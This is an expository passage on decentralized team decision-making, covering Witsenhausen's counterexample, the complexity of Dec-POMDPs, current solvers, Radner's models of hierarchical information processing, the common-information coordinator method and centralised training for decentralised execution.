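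Nobody has found the exact optimum. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) wrote the person-by-person condition as two equations, each containing both agents' rules. Solving them doesn't guarantee the best rules, because the linear solutions at the benchmark, which are not optimal, also satisfy them.

### When linear rules are best after all

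The benchmark puts only a small penalty on moving the state. If the penalty is large enough, or the state varies little enough, linear rules are optimal even though the information structure is the same. In a preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) claim to have found exactly where linear rules stop being optimal. If σ is at most 1/2, linear rules are optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, they are optimal only if k is above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, their formula gives a threshold of about 1.98, so the penalty would have to be nearly a hundred times as large as in the benchmark for linear rules to be optimal.

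To check their theorem numerically, they searched for rules better than the best linear one at 192 pairs of k and σ. They found 39, all on the side of the boundary where the theorem predicts them. Failure to find one elsewhere is weaker evidence, since a search can miss small improvements.

Lu and Li also argue that below the threshold, agent 1's optimal rule has no simple formula. The ratio of x₁ to x₀ does not settle to a limit as x₀ grows, so the rule cannot have a finite number of steps or be a finite combination of polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. If the proof is right, none of the staircases in the table can be exactly optimal, though they may be close. The fifth step that Mehmetoglu and colleagues added lowered the cost by only 0.0000003.

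Whether linear rules are optimal depends on the cost function as well as the information structure. Suppose the first part of the cost was k² times the square of the value agent 1 transmitted, and the second part was (x₀ − u₂)², so that agent 2 had to estimate the original x₀. Mahajan and Yüksel explain that linear rules would then be optimal, although agent 2 would still not know what agent 1 saw. In Witsenhausen's problem, agent 2 has to match a quantity that agent 1 can alter, so agent 1 can make the target easier to recognise.

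Zhu and Başar studied a longer chain, in which a middle agent's single action must both respond to a noisy signal and shape the state for the next agent. For three agents at the benchmark values, they found three linear solutions that small changes cannot improve. The best has a cost of about 0.90 and divides the work between the first two agents, while the others have costs of about 0.96. If the variance of x₀ falls from 25 to below about 21.9, or rises above about 28.2, a different solution becomes best and the agents' rules change abruptly. A designer who tunes such agents for one environment may therefore have to retune them from scratch after a modest change in it.

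### Which links to add

A designer can check for these difficulties by drawing an arrow from agent i to agent j wherever i's action can affect something j observes, directly or through other agents. The team is partially nested if, for every arrow, j knows what i knew when i acted.

In Witsenhausen's problem, the missing link would tell agent 2 the value of x₀. Agent 1 could then leave the state alone and agent 2 could set u₂ = x₀, reducing the cost to zero. The link would lower the cost by almost 0.167 for agents that would otherwise use the best known staircase, and by 0.96 for agents restricted to linear rules. So a designer should value communication more when the agents are simpler.

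Agent 1's action u₁ is what disturbs agent 2's observation, and reporting only that action would nearly work if the report were perfectly accurate. Agent 1 could set u₁ to a thousandth of x₀, and agent 2 could multiply the reported number by a thousand to recover x₀. But if the report contained noise, agent 1 would have to take larger actions to convey x₀, and signalling would again lower the team's utility.

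The link also has to be fast enough. Mahajan and colleagues describe networks in which agents share observations and actions after a delay. Suppose a generator's adjustment in a power grid takes three seconds to show up on a neighbour's meter. If the neighbour receives the generator's earlier observations within two seconds, it can allow for the adjustment before the change appears on its meter. If they take five seconds, the adjustment can signal what the generator observed before the observations themselves arrive.

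Sometimes it is easier to prevent one agent's action from altering what another sees. The ink factory could do this by surveying the shops before the extra printers arrive, which would raise the payoff from 0.79 under the best linear rules to 1.33. A communication link that told agent 2 what agent 1's survey showed would raise it to 2.17, so whether the link is better than the earlier survey depends on its cost.

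Some missing links make no difference. In an example from Mahajan and Yüksel, agent 1 sees x + w₁ + w₂, while agent 2 sees x + w₁ and agent 1's action, where x, w₁ and w₂ are independent Gaussian quantities. The cost is

(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁².

Agent 2 doesn't know what agent 1 saw, so the team is not partially nested. But agent 1 has only a noisier copy of agent 2's reading, so it has nothing useful to signal. To test for such cases, the designer can assume that the agents share the missing information, solve this easier problem, and check whether the solution uses that information. In this example's solution, agent 1 does nothing and agent 2 relies on its own reading, so the team can follow the same rules without sharing agent 1's reading.

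### Working without the link

If the designer can't add a link that matters, Ho and Chu's method no longer applies. Witsenhausen found another conversion in 1988, which turns most dynamic teams into static ones. It treats agent 2's reading as independent of agent 1's action, then multiplies the cost of each outcome by a factor that corrects the probabilities. The conversion helps prove that a best set of rules exists, but the correction depends on the actions and can destroy convexity. This happens in Witsenhausen's problem, so Radner's theorem doesn't apply to the static version.

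Lu and Li cite a result by Mitter and Sahai that rules using separate points can beat the best linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor, for suitable values of k and σ. They also cite work by Grover, Park and Sahai, who found strategies that perform within a constant factor of the optimum for all values of k and σ. A designer can therefore get a useful guarantee without finding the best rules.

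Signalling also makes the agents depend more on knowing each other's rules. Suppose that at the benchmark agent 1 moves the state to 5 or −5, but agent 2 makes the linear estimate that would be best if agent 1 did nothing. Moving the state then adds 0.40 to the expected cost without any benefit, for a total of 1.37. If instead agent 1 does nothing and agent 2 interprets every positive reading as 5 and every negative one as −5, the expected cost is about 10.9. A designer who can't ensure that both agents use the same points would do better to leave agent 1 idle and give agent 2 the linear estimate, for an expected cost of 0.96.

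## How much computation do the best rules take?

Each shipyard agent saw one of two possible prices and chose one of two actions, so the designer had only 16 pairs of rules to compare. In general, an agent with m possible observations and k actions has kᵐ rules, because it can pair any of its actions with each observation. An agent with 10 possible observations and 5 actions has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules, and a team of four such agents has about 9 × 10²⁷ combinations of rules.

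The number of possible policies grows much faster when agents act repeatedly, because a policy may respond to everything the agent has seen so far. Suppose an agent has 3 actions and receives one of 2 observations after each step. Its policy specifies one action for the first step, one for each of the 2 possible observations at the second, one for each of the 4 possible observation sequences at the third, and so on. Over h steps, the policy specifies 2ʰ − 1 actions, so the agent has 3^(2ʰ − 1) possible policies.

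| Steps | Entries in one policy | Policies for one agent | Pairs of policies for two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would take under two and a half days for four steps, but about 12 trillion years for five. Researchers test planning programs on DecTiger, a problem with these dimensions in which two agents listen at two doors until they are confident enough to open the one without a tiger behind it.

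### Why the search does not split into one search per agent

A problem can be easy to solve even when there are many possible rules. If the other three agents' rules are fixed, the fourth agent can pick the best of its 5 actions for each of its 10 observations separately. This takes 50 evaluations, instead of 9,765,625 to compare every possible rule.

Suppose instead that all four agents pool their observations. They may see any of 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations of observations and can respond to each with any of 5⁴ = 625 combinations of actions. That gives 625 to the power 10,000 possible plans, far more than 9 × 10²⁷. Yet finding the best plan takes only 10,000 × 625 = 6.25 million evaluations, because the best response to one combination of observations doesn't depend on the response to any other.

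Agents that can't pool their observations can't use this shortcut, because the best action for any one observation depends on the other agents' whole rules, as with Arrow's managers. Peralez, Delage and colleagues call this "decision entanglement" in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024). The problem gets worse over many steps, when one agent's actions also affect what the others see.

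A designer can still improve the rules one agent at a time, using 50 evaluations per agent, but the resulting rules may be only person-by-person optimal. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, thought this risk was the real source of the difficulty. Person-by-person optimal rules are relatively easy to find, but when the payoff isn't concave, there is no simple test of whether they are also team-optimal.

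### Teams that act once

Perhaps some cleverer method could find the best rules without comparing so many. Computer scientists study such questions by asking how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of that length. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

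A team problem takes this form if the designer asks whether any set of rules achieves a given expected payoff. A set that does is proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can convert every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most complexity theorists strongly believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved this.

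Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that finding the best rules for a static team is NP-hard when the sets of observations and actions are finite. The problem stays NP-hard even if there are only two agents with two actions each, every loss is 0 or 1, and only the number of possible observations grows.

Tsitsiklis and Athans also considered a problem that involves no averaging. For each combination of observations, only some combinations of actions are satisfactory, and the problem is to decide whether the agents have rules that always produce a satisfactory combination without communicating. An earlier paper by Tsitsiklis and the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou had shown that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for two agents with two actions each, but that the problem becomes NP-complete if one of them has a third action. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that it is also NP-complete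 for three agents with two actions each.

The proof for three agents starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT problem consists of a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. In the corresponding team problem, each agent sees the number of one variable and answers "true" or "false" without knowing which variables the others see. If all three see the same variable, they must give the same answer. If they see variables 1, 2 and 3 respectively, they must not answer "false, true, false", because that would violate the clause above. Every other clause likewise rules out one combination of answers.

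An agent's rule is then a list of truth values, one for each variable. All three agents must use the same list, because they might all see the same variable. So rules that never fail exist if and only if some assignment makes every clause true. A fast method for designing such teams would solve 3SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

With two agents and two actions each, every restriction involves only two truth values, so fast algorithms for two-variable clauses can tell whether the agents can always succeed. If they can't, it is hard to find the rules that fail least often, just as it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies as many two-variable clauses as possible.

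Problems sometimes get easier when the answers can be any number. For example, linear programming is in P, but it becomes NP-hard if the answers must be whole numbers. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) showed that team problems in general stay hard even then. They let two agents' observations and actions take any value between 0 and 1, and required the cost to change no faster than these values do. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the lowest possible cost to within a chosen error, for every such cost function, in time polynomial in one divided by the error. Quadratic teams of the kind Radner studied are easier because their payoffs are concave.

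Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete, which they thought explained why earlier attempts to solve it had failed. But their proof relies on elaborate distributions for the state and the noise, so it doesn't show that the benchmark, where both are normally distributed, is hard. Numerical searches have done well on that benchmark.

### Teams that act over many steps

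Problems with many steps call for larger classes:

- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which means at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in the length of the description.
- NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.

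Each of the classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXP and NEXP contains the one before it. Nobody knows whether P and NP differ, but mathematicians have proved that P and EXP do, so P and NEXP also differ.

For a single agent that sees the whole state at every step, the planning problem is in P. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that it is NEXP-complete with two agents if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. So no polynomial-time algorithm exists for finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs, even if P equals NP. If EXP and NEXP differ, as most researchers expect, even exponential time isn't enough in the worst case.

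The result still holds if the two agents could work out the whole state by comparing their observations. An earlier paper with the same title, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), proved this only for three or more agents. If the agents act forever, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. Peralez and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein that accepting rules merely close to the best does not help in the worst case.

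The proof in the earlier paper converts a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle gives several types of square tile, with lists of which types may go side by side and which may go one above the other. The task is to decide whether the tiles can fill an n-by-n board with a particular type in the top left corner. The puzzle is NEXP-complete because its description gives n in binary, so about 20 digits can specify a board a million squares on each side.

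In the team problem, the environment picks two squares at random. It reveals the coordinates of one to agent 1 and the coordinates of the other to agent 2, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose a point in any of these cases:

- they have the same square and name different tiles;
- they have neighbouring squares and name tiles that may not sit next to each other in that way;
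- agent 1 has the corner square and names the wrong tile for it.

Otherwise the payoff is zero. Neither agent knows where the other's square is, so they can be sure never to lose a point only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole board. They can therefore achieve an expected payoff of zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

For a board with a million squares on each side, this takes about 80 steps, but each agent's policy must specify a tile for every one of about 10¹² squares. As the environment reveals the digits of the coordinates, it stores only a few facts about them, such as whether the two squares are neighbours. It doesn't need to store the coordinates themselves, so the description of the team problem stays short.

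A single agent with partial information can summarise its whole history in a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. Agents with different histories share no belief state, and each must also allow for what the others may have seen. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to this difference.

### What sensors and messages change

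Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the Dec-POMDP and assumed that they arrive instantly and without errors. The designer then has to choose what each agent sends as well as how it acts. Each entry in the table below is the complexity class for which the design problem is complete.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Communication may cost something | Free communication |
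|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| The agents see the whole state between them | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| The agents see only part of the state, even between them | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| The agents see nothing | NP | NP | NP |

If sending messages doesn't lower the team's utility, no plan does better than one in which every agent reports everything it sees. The team then amounts to a single agent with all the sensors. If messages can lower utility, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because the loss may be too large for any message to be worth sending. Agents that see nothing have nothing to report, so the designer only has to choose a sequence of actions in advance.

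The table shows how hard it is to find the best policies, but not how well they perform. A designer could reduce the complexity from NEXP to NP by switching off all the sensors, but Pynadath and Tambe expect the team would then perform worse.

They recommended investing in communication because it can greatly simplify the design. They also recommended adding sensors until the agents together can see the whole state. According to their own table, though, the extra sensors reduce the worst-case complexity only if communication is free or every agent can see the whole state by itself.

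Even a problem in P may be too large to solve. Pynadath and Tambe point out that the time still depends on the number of states, which may be enormous. The number of joint actions can be too, since 20 agents with 5 actions each have about 10¹⁴ combinations.

### The designer's computation and the agent's

The hardness results apply to finding the rules, which in team theory the designer does before the agents act. Carrying out the rules may be easy. Each of the four agents at the start of this section only has to look up its observation in a table with ten entries.

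Over many steps, the lookup may still be quick, but the table can become too large to store. With two possible observations per step, a policy for 40 steps has about 1.1 trillion entries. The designer can avoid this by giving the agent a limited memory. An agent with four memory states needs 4 × 2 = 8 entries for each step, or 320 in total. Each entry specifies an action and the next memory state. However, the best policy with limited memory may achieve lower expected utility than the best policy with unlimited memory.

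An agent may need little computation to follow the best rules once somebody else has found them, so it is misleading to say that the rules take more computation than a single agent can supply. If the agents have to find the rules themselves, the search may be too much for one agent, but it may also be too much for all of them together. In the earlier example, going from four steps to five multiplies the number of pairs of policies by about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. If a thousand agents shared an exhaustive search equally, each would still have nearly two trillion times as much work as one agent had with four steps.

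Communication can move some of the computation from the design stage to the time when the agents act. If the four agents pool their observations first, they don't need a prepared plan and can compare the 625 combinations of actions for what they have seen. Without messages, a designer would have to search among 9 × 10²⁷ sets of rules. Tsitsiklis and Athans suggested that a message might be worth sending for this reason even if it leads to no better decision than sending nothing. The net value of an information structure, V(η) − C(η), doesn't include this saving in computation.

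### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A problem can be NP-hard or NEXP-hard even if most of the cases designers meet are easy. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that an algorithm's average performance may matter more in practice, but said it is difficult to analyse. The hard cases in the hardness proofs are artificial, because their payoffs encode logic puzzles and tilings. Many real teams have more structure, which sometimes makes a fast algorithm possible.

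In one example, two sensors each send a yes-or-no message to a centre, which must decide whether a signal is present. If the sensors' errors are independent given whether a signal is present, the best rule for each sensor is to send "yes" when its evidence for a signal is stronger than some threshold. A sensor with 10 possible readings has 11 thresholds to consider, so the designer compares 121 pairs of thresholds instead of about one million pairs of possible rules. If the errors may be related, threshold rules may no longer be best, and the problem is NP-complete.

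In other cases, having closely related observations reduces the computation. Suppose two agents measure the same quantity and their readings never differ by more than D. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed that the time needed to check whether the agents have rules that always work then grows only polynomially with the number of possible readings, but exponentially with D.

Some classes of many-step problems are easier too. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, studied teams in which the agents' observations are independent, or one agent's actions don't affect how another's part of the world changes. The classes they identified range in complexity from NEXP down to P, and the paper gives polynomial-time algorithms for some classes in which the agents must reach a goal. Adding communication didn't change the worst-case complexity of any class they considered.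 Pynadath and Tambe's table shows the same result when communicating may lower the team's utility.

### What current solvers can handle

Exact solvers avoid examining most of the policies. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes generalised multi-agent A*, which builds joint policies one step at a time. For each unfinished policy, it calculates an optimistic estimate of the total payoff. If that estimate is no higher than the payoff of the best complete policy so far, the solver discards the unfinished policy and every way of completing it. The solver still finds a team-optimal policy because the estimates are never too low.

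A more recent exact solver, RS-MAA*, uses smaller search steps and groups together histories that the agents can treat alike. Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*, report that it reaches 10 steps on BoxPushing, a test problem in which two robots move boxes, and 6 steps on a problem called Grid. Each robot in BoxPushing has 4 actions and 5 possible observations. Over 10 steps, the number of policies for one robot has nearly 1.5 million digits, so the number of policies is a poor predictor of how long a good solver will take. But on longer versions of these problems, RS-MAA* ran out of memory while computing even the estimates of this kind that take the least computation.

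*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) extends RS-MAA* to teams whose members can communicate only some of the time, and the extended algorithm still finds the best policies. Peralez and colleagues have the planner choose the agents' rules for each step one agent at a time, although the agents will act simultaneously. The basic planning operation then takes polynomial instead of doubly exponential time, but the planner has to perform it more times. They report better results than earlier near-optimal solvers on problems with two agents and with many.

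Many planners also track the probability of every joint history, and the number of joint histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two agents with two possible observations each have over a million after ten steps. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) notes that this growth happens even if every action has a certain outcome, because the agents may still be unsure of the initial state. The paper's solver avoids tracking joint histories and is meant for problems with thousands of observations per agent, but it searches only for person-by-person optimal policies.

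Koops and colleagues' approximate solver lets agents remember only a limited window of recent history. On most test problems, it matches or beats the best policies that other solvers had found. DecTiger is small but remains difficult. With a window of three, the solver found better policies for it than two earlier programs had. Even better policies exist with a window of four, but the solver missed them because there are so many policies to search.

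The designer also needs to know how far an approximate policy might be from the best one. Koops and colleagues compute an upper limit on the best possible payoff by assuming that the agents learn the true state from time to time. This method can handle more steps than RS-MAA*, but its limits tend to be looser where both methods work.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, accept a less ambitious goal in exchange for guaranteed speed. Their agents have a fixed number of memory states, and the solver improves one agent's policy at a time. It reaches a person-by-person optimal set of policies in time that is polynomial in the size of the problem. That set may be a poor one, as their small example illustrates:

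| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents start by choosing A 90% of the time. Agent 1 expects 0.8 from A and −8.4 from B, so it switches to always choosing A. Agent 2 does the same, and they remain at a payoff of 2. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues make the solver favour risk at first. It maximises the average of e^(λx), where x is the payoff and λ is a positive number, instead of the average of x. This gives high payoffs extra weight. With λ = 1, agent 1's score is about 6.7 for A and about 40 for B, so it chooses B. Agent 2 then does the same, and they earn 6.

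The solver gradually reduces λ until it is maximising the ordinary average again. The method can still end at a poor solution, but Sinha and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the best existing solvers on several standard test problems. Giving the agents more memory states improved the results.

Most of these tests involve only a few agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) deals with large teams made up of a few groups of interchangeable agents. Its solver counts how many agents in each group follow each policy and ignores which ones they are. If 100 interchangeable agents can each follow one of three policies, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to assign the policies but only 5,151 possible sets of counts. The complexity then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially. This holds only while the number of groups, the number of steps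 and the sets of actions and observations stay fixed, so planning many steps ahead is still difficult.

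## How can the computation be divided or avoided?

Firms employ many administrators who start out with no information that their colleagues lack. Marschak and Radner's theory gives no reason to hire them. As Van Zandt and Radner (1996) pointed out in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, an agent without observations of its own has nothing to report, so adding it only raises the cost of communication. These administrators are useful because one manager can't process all the information in time.

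Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity. He judged an organisation by the number of processors it uses and the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose N numbers arrive at the same time and the organisation needs their sum. In each cycle, a processor can read one number, either one of the original numbers or another processor's subtotal, and add it to its running total.

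Many team decisions require computing little more than a sum. If the printer firm ran 1,024 equally accurate demand surveys and pooled the results, its best estimate of demand would depend only on their total. The resource manager in Groves and Radner's model needs an average of the enterprises' replies. The same analysis covers other operations that processors can carry out in groups, such as finding the highest of N bids.

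One processor needs N cycles, or 1,024 for 1,024 numbers. If P processors share the numbers equally, they have their subtotals after N/P cycles. Half of them then each read a subtotal from the other half, which leaves half as many subtotals, and they repeat this until one remains. When P is a power of two that divides N, the delay is

N/P + log₂P.

| Processors | Cycles to form subtotals | Cycles to combine them | Total delay | Numbers read in all |
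|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 512 | 1 | 513 | 1,025 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 | 1,055 |
| 128 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 1,151 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 1,535 |

Thirty-two processors cut the delay by 96% and together read only 31 more numbers than one processor would. After that the gains shrink quickly, and going from 128 processors to 512 saves four cycles.

The shape of the hierarchy also affects how long the computation takes. In a conventional office, 32 clerks might each add 32 numbers and then hand their subtotals to a head, who adds them up while the clerks wait. That takes 64 cycles and 33 people. In the faster arrangement, the processor that produces the final answer starts by adding 32 raw numbers, as the other processors do. It then adds five subtotals, which cover 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers.

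No arrangement takes fewer than 11 cycles. After one cycle, a running total covers one number. Each further cycle can at most double that coverage, by adding a subtotal that covers just as many numbers, so t cycles cover at most 2^(t − 1) numbers. The minimum delay therefore grows slowly but without limit as the amount of data increases. About a million numbers would take 21 cycles, even with a million processors.

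Radner also considered organisations that receive one batch of data after another. If 1,024 new numbers arrive every 64 cycles, a single processor falls further behind with each batch. Sixteen processors that take the batches in turn can keep up, but each answer still arrives 1,024 cycles after its data. To get answers sooner, they have to split each batch among themselves.

### Old news

In Radner's model, dividing the work always reduces the delay, until the delay reaches its minimum. Van Zandt and Radner found that this can fail when a decision is due every period and new data keep arriving. A manager can't read current data while reading a subordinate's report. They compare this to choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's summary of the last five days' news.

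In a simple version of this choice, a manager must predict tomorrow's total sales for many independent shops and has time to read one more number. She can read today's figure from one shop or an assistant's total for two shops from yesterday. Let b be the fraction of a shop's departure from its usual sales that persists from one day to the next, and let each shop's sales have a variance of 1. Today's figure then reduces the variance of her prediction error by b², and the assistant's total reduces it by 2b⁴. The assistant's total is better when b is 0.9 (a reduction of 1.31, compared with 0.81), but today's figure is better when b is 0.6 (0.36, compared with 0.26). In one of Van Zandt and Radner's examples, it is best to leave each decision to a single manager even though extra managers cost nothing.

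A large firm can avoid the costs and delays of a headquarters by operating as a collection of small firms, but Van Zandt and Radner point out that its units must then stop coordinating. This answers economists' earlier argument that a large firm should never have higher unit costs than a small one, because it could always split itself up this way. In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) list two informational advantages of size: risks average out, and more units share the same information and its cost. The disadvantage is that processing takes longer, so decisions use less recent information. Returns to size can rise or fall, depending on the statistical assumptions.

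In *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, Van Zandt found that a hierarchy can usefully grow larger if lower offices make some of the decisions. Its best size is still limited, because in a large enough hierarchy the top office's work is worth less than it costs. The best size is also smaller when the environment changes faster.

### Team size and the ability to coordinate

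Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, leave out the details of who reads what and give each human or AI worker a single score for coordination. In their introductory example, a firm has m workers with competence L, which measures how good they are at the tasks themselves, and average coordination c. Its output per worker is

L · e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The exponential term represents the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. If c is below 1, the last term represents the increasing difficulty of working with more colleagues. Output per worker is highest when

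m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

The best firm size is 6 workers at c = 0.75, 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. When c is 1 or more, it has no limit. Workers who are twice as competent produce twice as much, but the best firm size stays the same because competence doesn't appear in the formula.

A worker can therefore be valuable without being good at any task. In the example, three coders and three writers produce about 83 units. Adding a coordinator who is bad at both coding and writing but has a coordination score of 0.97 raises output to 91. AI agents that coordinate as well as the average human in the example would do best in firms of about seven copies, no matter how good each copy was at its tasks.

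Imas and colleagues think AI agents may eventually avoid the limits on human coordination, because copies of one model can pursue a common objective and pass on their complete working state. They also cite evidence that today's agents are far from avoiding these limits, including a study in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning tasks by 39% to 70%.

The formula assumes a relationship between coordination and size that Imas and colleagues admit is somewhat ad hoc. Their general model relaxes this assumption but still doesn't explain where a coordination score comes from. Even though Radner's processors are already identical and honest and work toward one goal, they need at least 11 cycles to add 1,024 numbers. Reading a complete working state also takes time. Imas and colleagues cite Radner's 1993 model as a case where returns to scale can increase, but Van Zandt and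 Radner thought that model would very probably produce decreasing returns eventually once delay was penalized.

### An imaginary coordinator

Each agent's best action depends on the others' entire rules, and faster processing doesn't remove this difficulty. The common-information method reduces it by using what all the agents know. Ashutosh Nayyar, Aditya Mahajan and Demosthenis Teneketzis developed the method in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). Others had already used versions of it for particular cases, such as agents that share their observations after a delay, according to *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013).

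The method works as follows:

1. Divide what each agent knows into common information, which all the agents have, and private information.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information.
3. Let the coordinator give each agent a rule that specifies an action for each piece of private information the agent might have.
4. Each agent applies its rule to its actual private information.
5. Everyone adds any new common information, and the coordinator issues new rules for the next step.

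The coordinator is a single decision maker whose "actions" are lists of rules, so the designer can use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each has the common information and can do the coordinator's calculation itself.

In the shipyard, suppose both agents learn from a notice each morning whether filling a second order will cost 20, 30, 45 or 60. Each agent then sees its own price, which is 40 or 24.

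| Cost on the notice | Coordinator's rules |
|---|---|
| 20 | Both accept at any price |
| 30 | Both accept only at 40 |
| 45 | Both accept only at 40 |
| 60 | Agent 1 accepts at any price, agent 2 never accepts |

There are eight combinations of notice and price, so each agent has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules and the designer would have to compare 65,536 pairs. The coordinator can handle each notice separately, so it only has to compare 16 pairs of rules per notice, or 64 in all. When the notice shows 60, it would be just as good for agent 2 to accept and agent 1 to refuse, so agents that do the calculation separately need to agree on how to break ties.

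Over many steps, the coordinator keeps a list of probabilities for the state of the world and the agents' private information. This list replaces the whole history of common information, just as a belief state replaces a single agent's history. The method can handle signalling because the coordinator knows which rules it issued and can therefore learn from any action that everyone sees, such as a refusal in the shipyard.

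The amount of computation saved depends on how much information stays private. In the earlier example, two agents each have 3 actions and receive one of 2 observations per step. If they share each observation after a fixed delay, only the most recent ones stay private.

| Recent observations still private | Possible private histories | Rules per agent | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 81 |
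| 2 | 4 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 43 million |
| 4 | 16 | 43 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

These numbers are the same at the fortieth step as at the fifth, whereas without any sharing each agent would have over 500 billion possible private histories by the fortieth step. But the coordinator must choose a pair of rules for every list of probabilities that might arise, and each choice requires solving a static team problem, which is NP-hard in general. If the agents have no common information, the coordinator's problem is the same as the designer's, and the method saves no computation.

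*Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (Saldi, 2023) extends the method to observations and actions that can vary continuously. A rule is then a function on infinitely many possible observations, so a best set of rules is not guaranteed to exist. Saldi proves that one does exist for static teams under certain continuity conditions. To compute the rules, he suggests approximations such as rounding the observations to a finite set of values.

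The common information also has to be common knowledge. If the morning notice sometimes fails to reach agent 2, and agent 1 can't tell when, the two agents may follow a combination of rules that the coordinator didn't choose.

### Training together and acting apart

When a team problem is too large for any of these calculations, researchers usually have the agents learn their policies in a simulator. They may give the learning algorithm information that the agents won't have when they act. This is usually called centralised training for decentralised execution.

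In a typical design, each agent has a neural network that chooses actions from the agent's own observations. During training, another network, called the critic, estimates the team's future payoff from all the agents' observations and actions, and often from the true state. The algorithm uses these estimates to adjust each agent's network. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each agent keeps only its own network. Often all the agents use copies of one network, which also takes as input a number identifying the agent.

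The printer and ink agents could learn this way. The critic would receive the true demand and both survey results, while each agent would receive only its own survey result. Since the payoff is concave, repeated small adjustments should bring both agents' multipliers close to 2/3. This method doesn't require listing the possible policies, and the memory a network needs doesn't grow with the number of steps the agents act for.

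In exchange, the designer gives up the guarantee of a team-optimal result. The agents' policies can settle on an inferior outcome, such as (B, B) in the earlier A/B table. This can happen even if the critic correctly values (A, A) at 10, because each agent adjusts its policy based on what the other currently does.

With so few possibilities, the designer could read the best pair from the critic. This doesn't work when agents have private observations, because the best pair may depend on both observations and neither agent can see both. Some methods restrict the critic so that agents can choose separately. QMIX, a widely used method from 2018, gives each agent its own score for each action and requires that the estimated team payoff never fall when one agent's score rises. If each agent then chooses its highest-scoring action, together they maximize the estimated team payoff. But a critic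 restricted this way can't represent even the A/B table, where A is better for one agent only if the other chooses A too.

A critic that takes only the true state as input can also undervalue gathering information. In DecTiger, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the critic gives the same estimate before and after the agents listen. Listening then seems only to reduce the reward, although the agents need it to find the tiger. The designer can avoid this by also giving the critic what the agents have observed.

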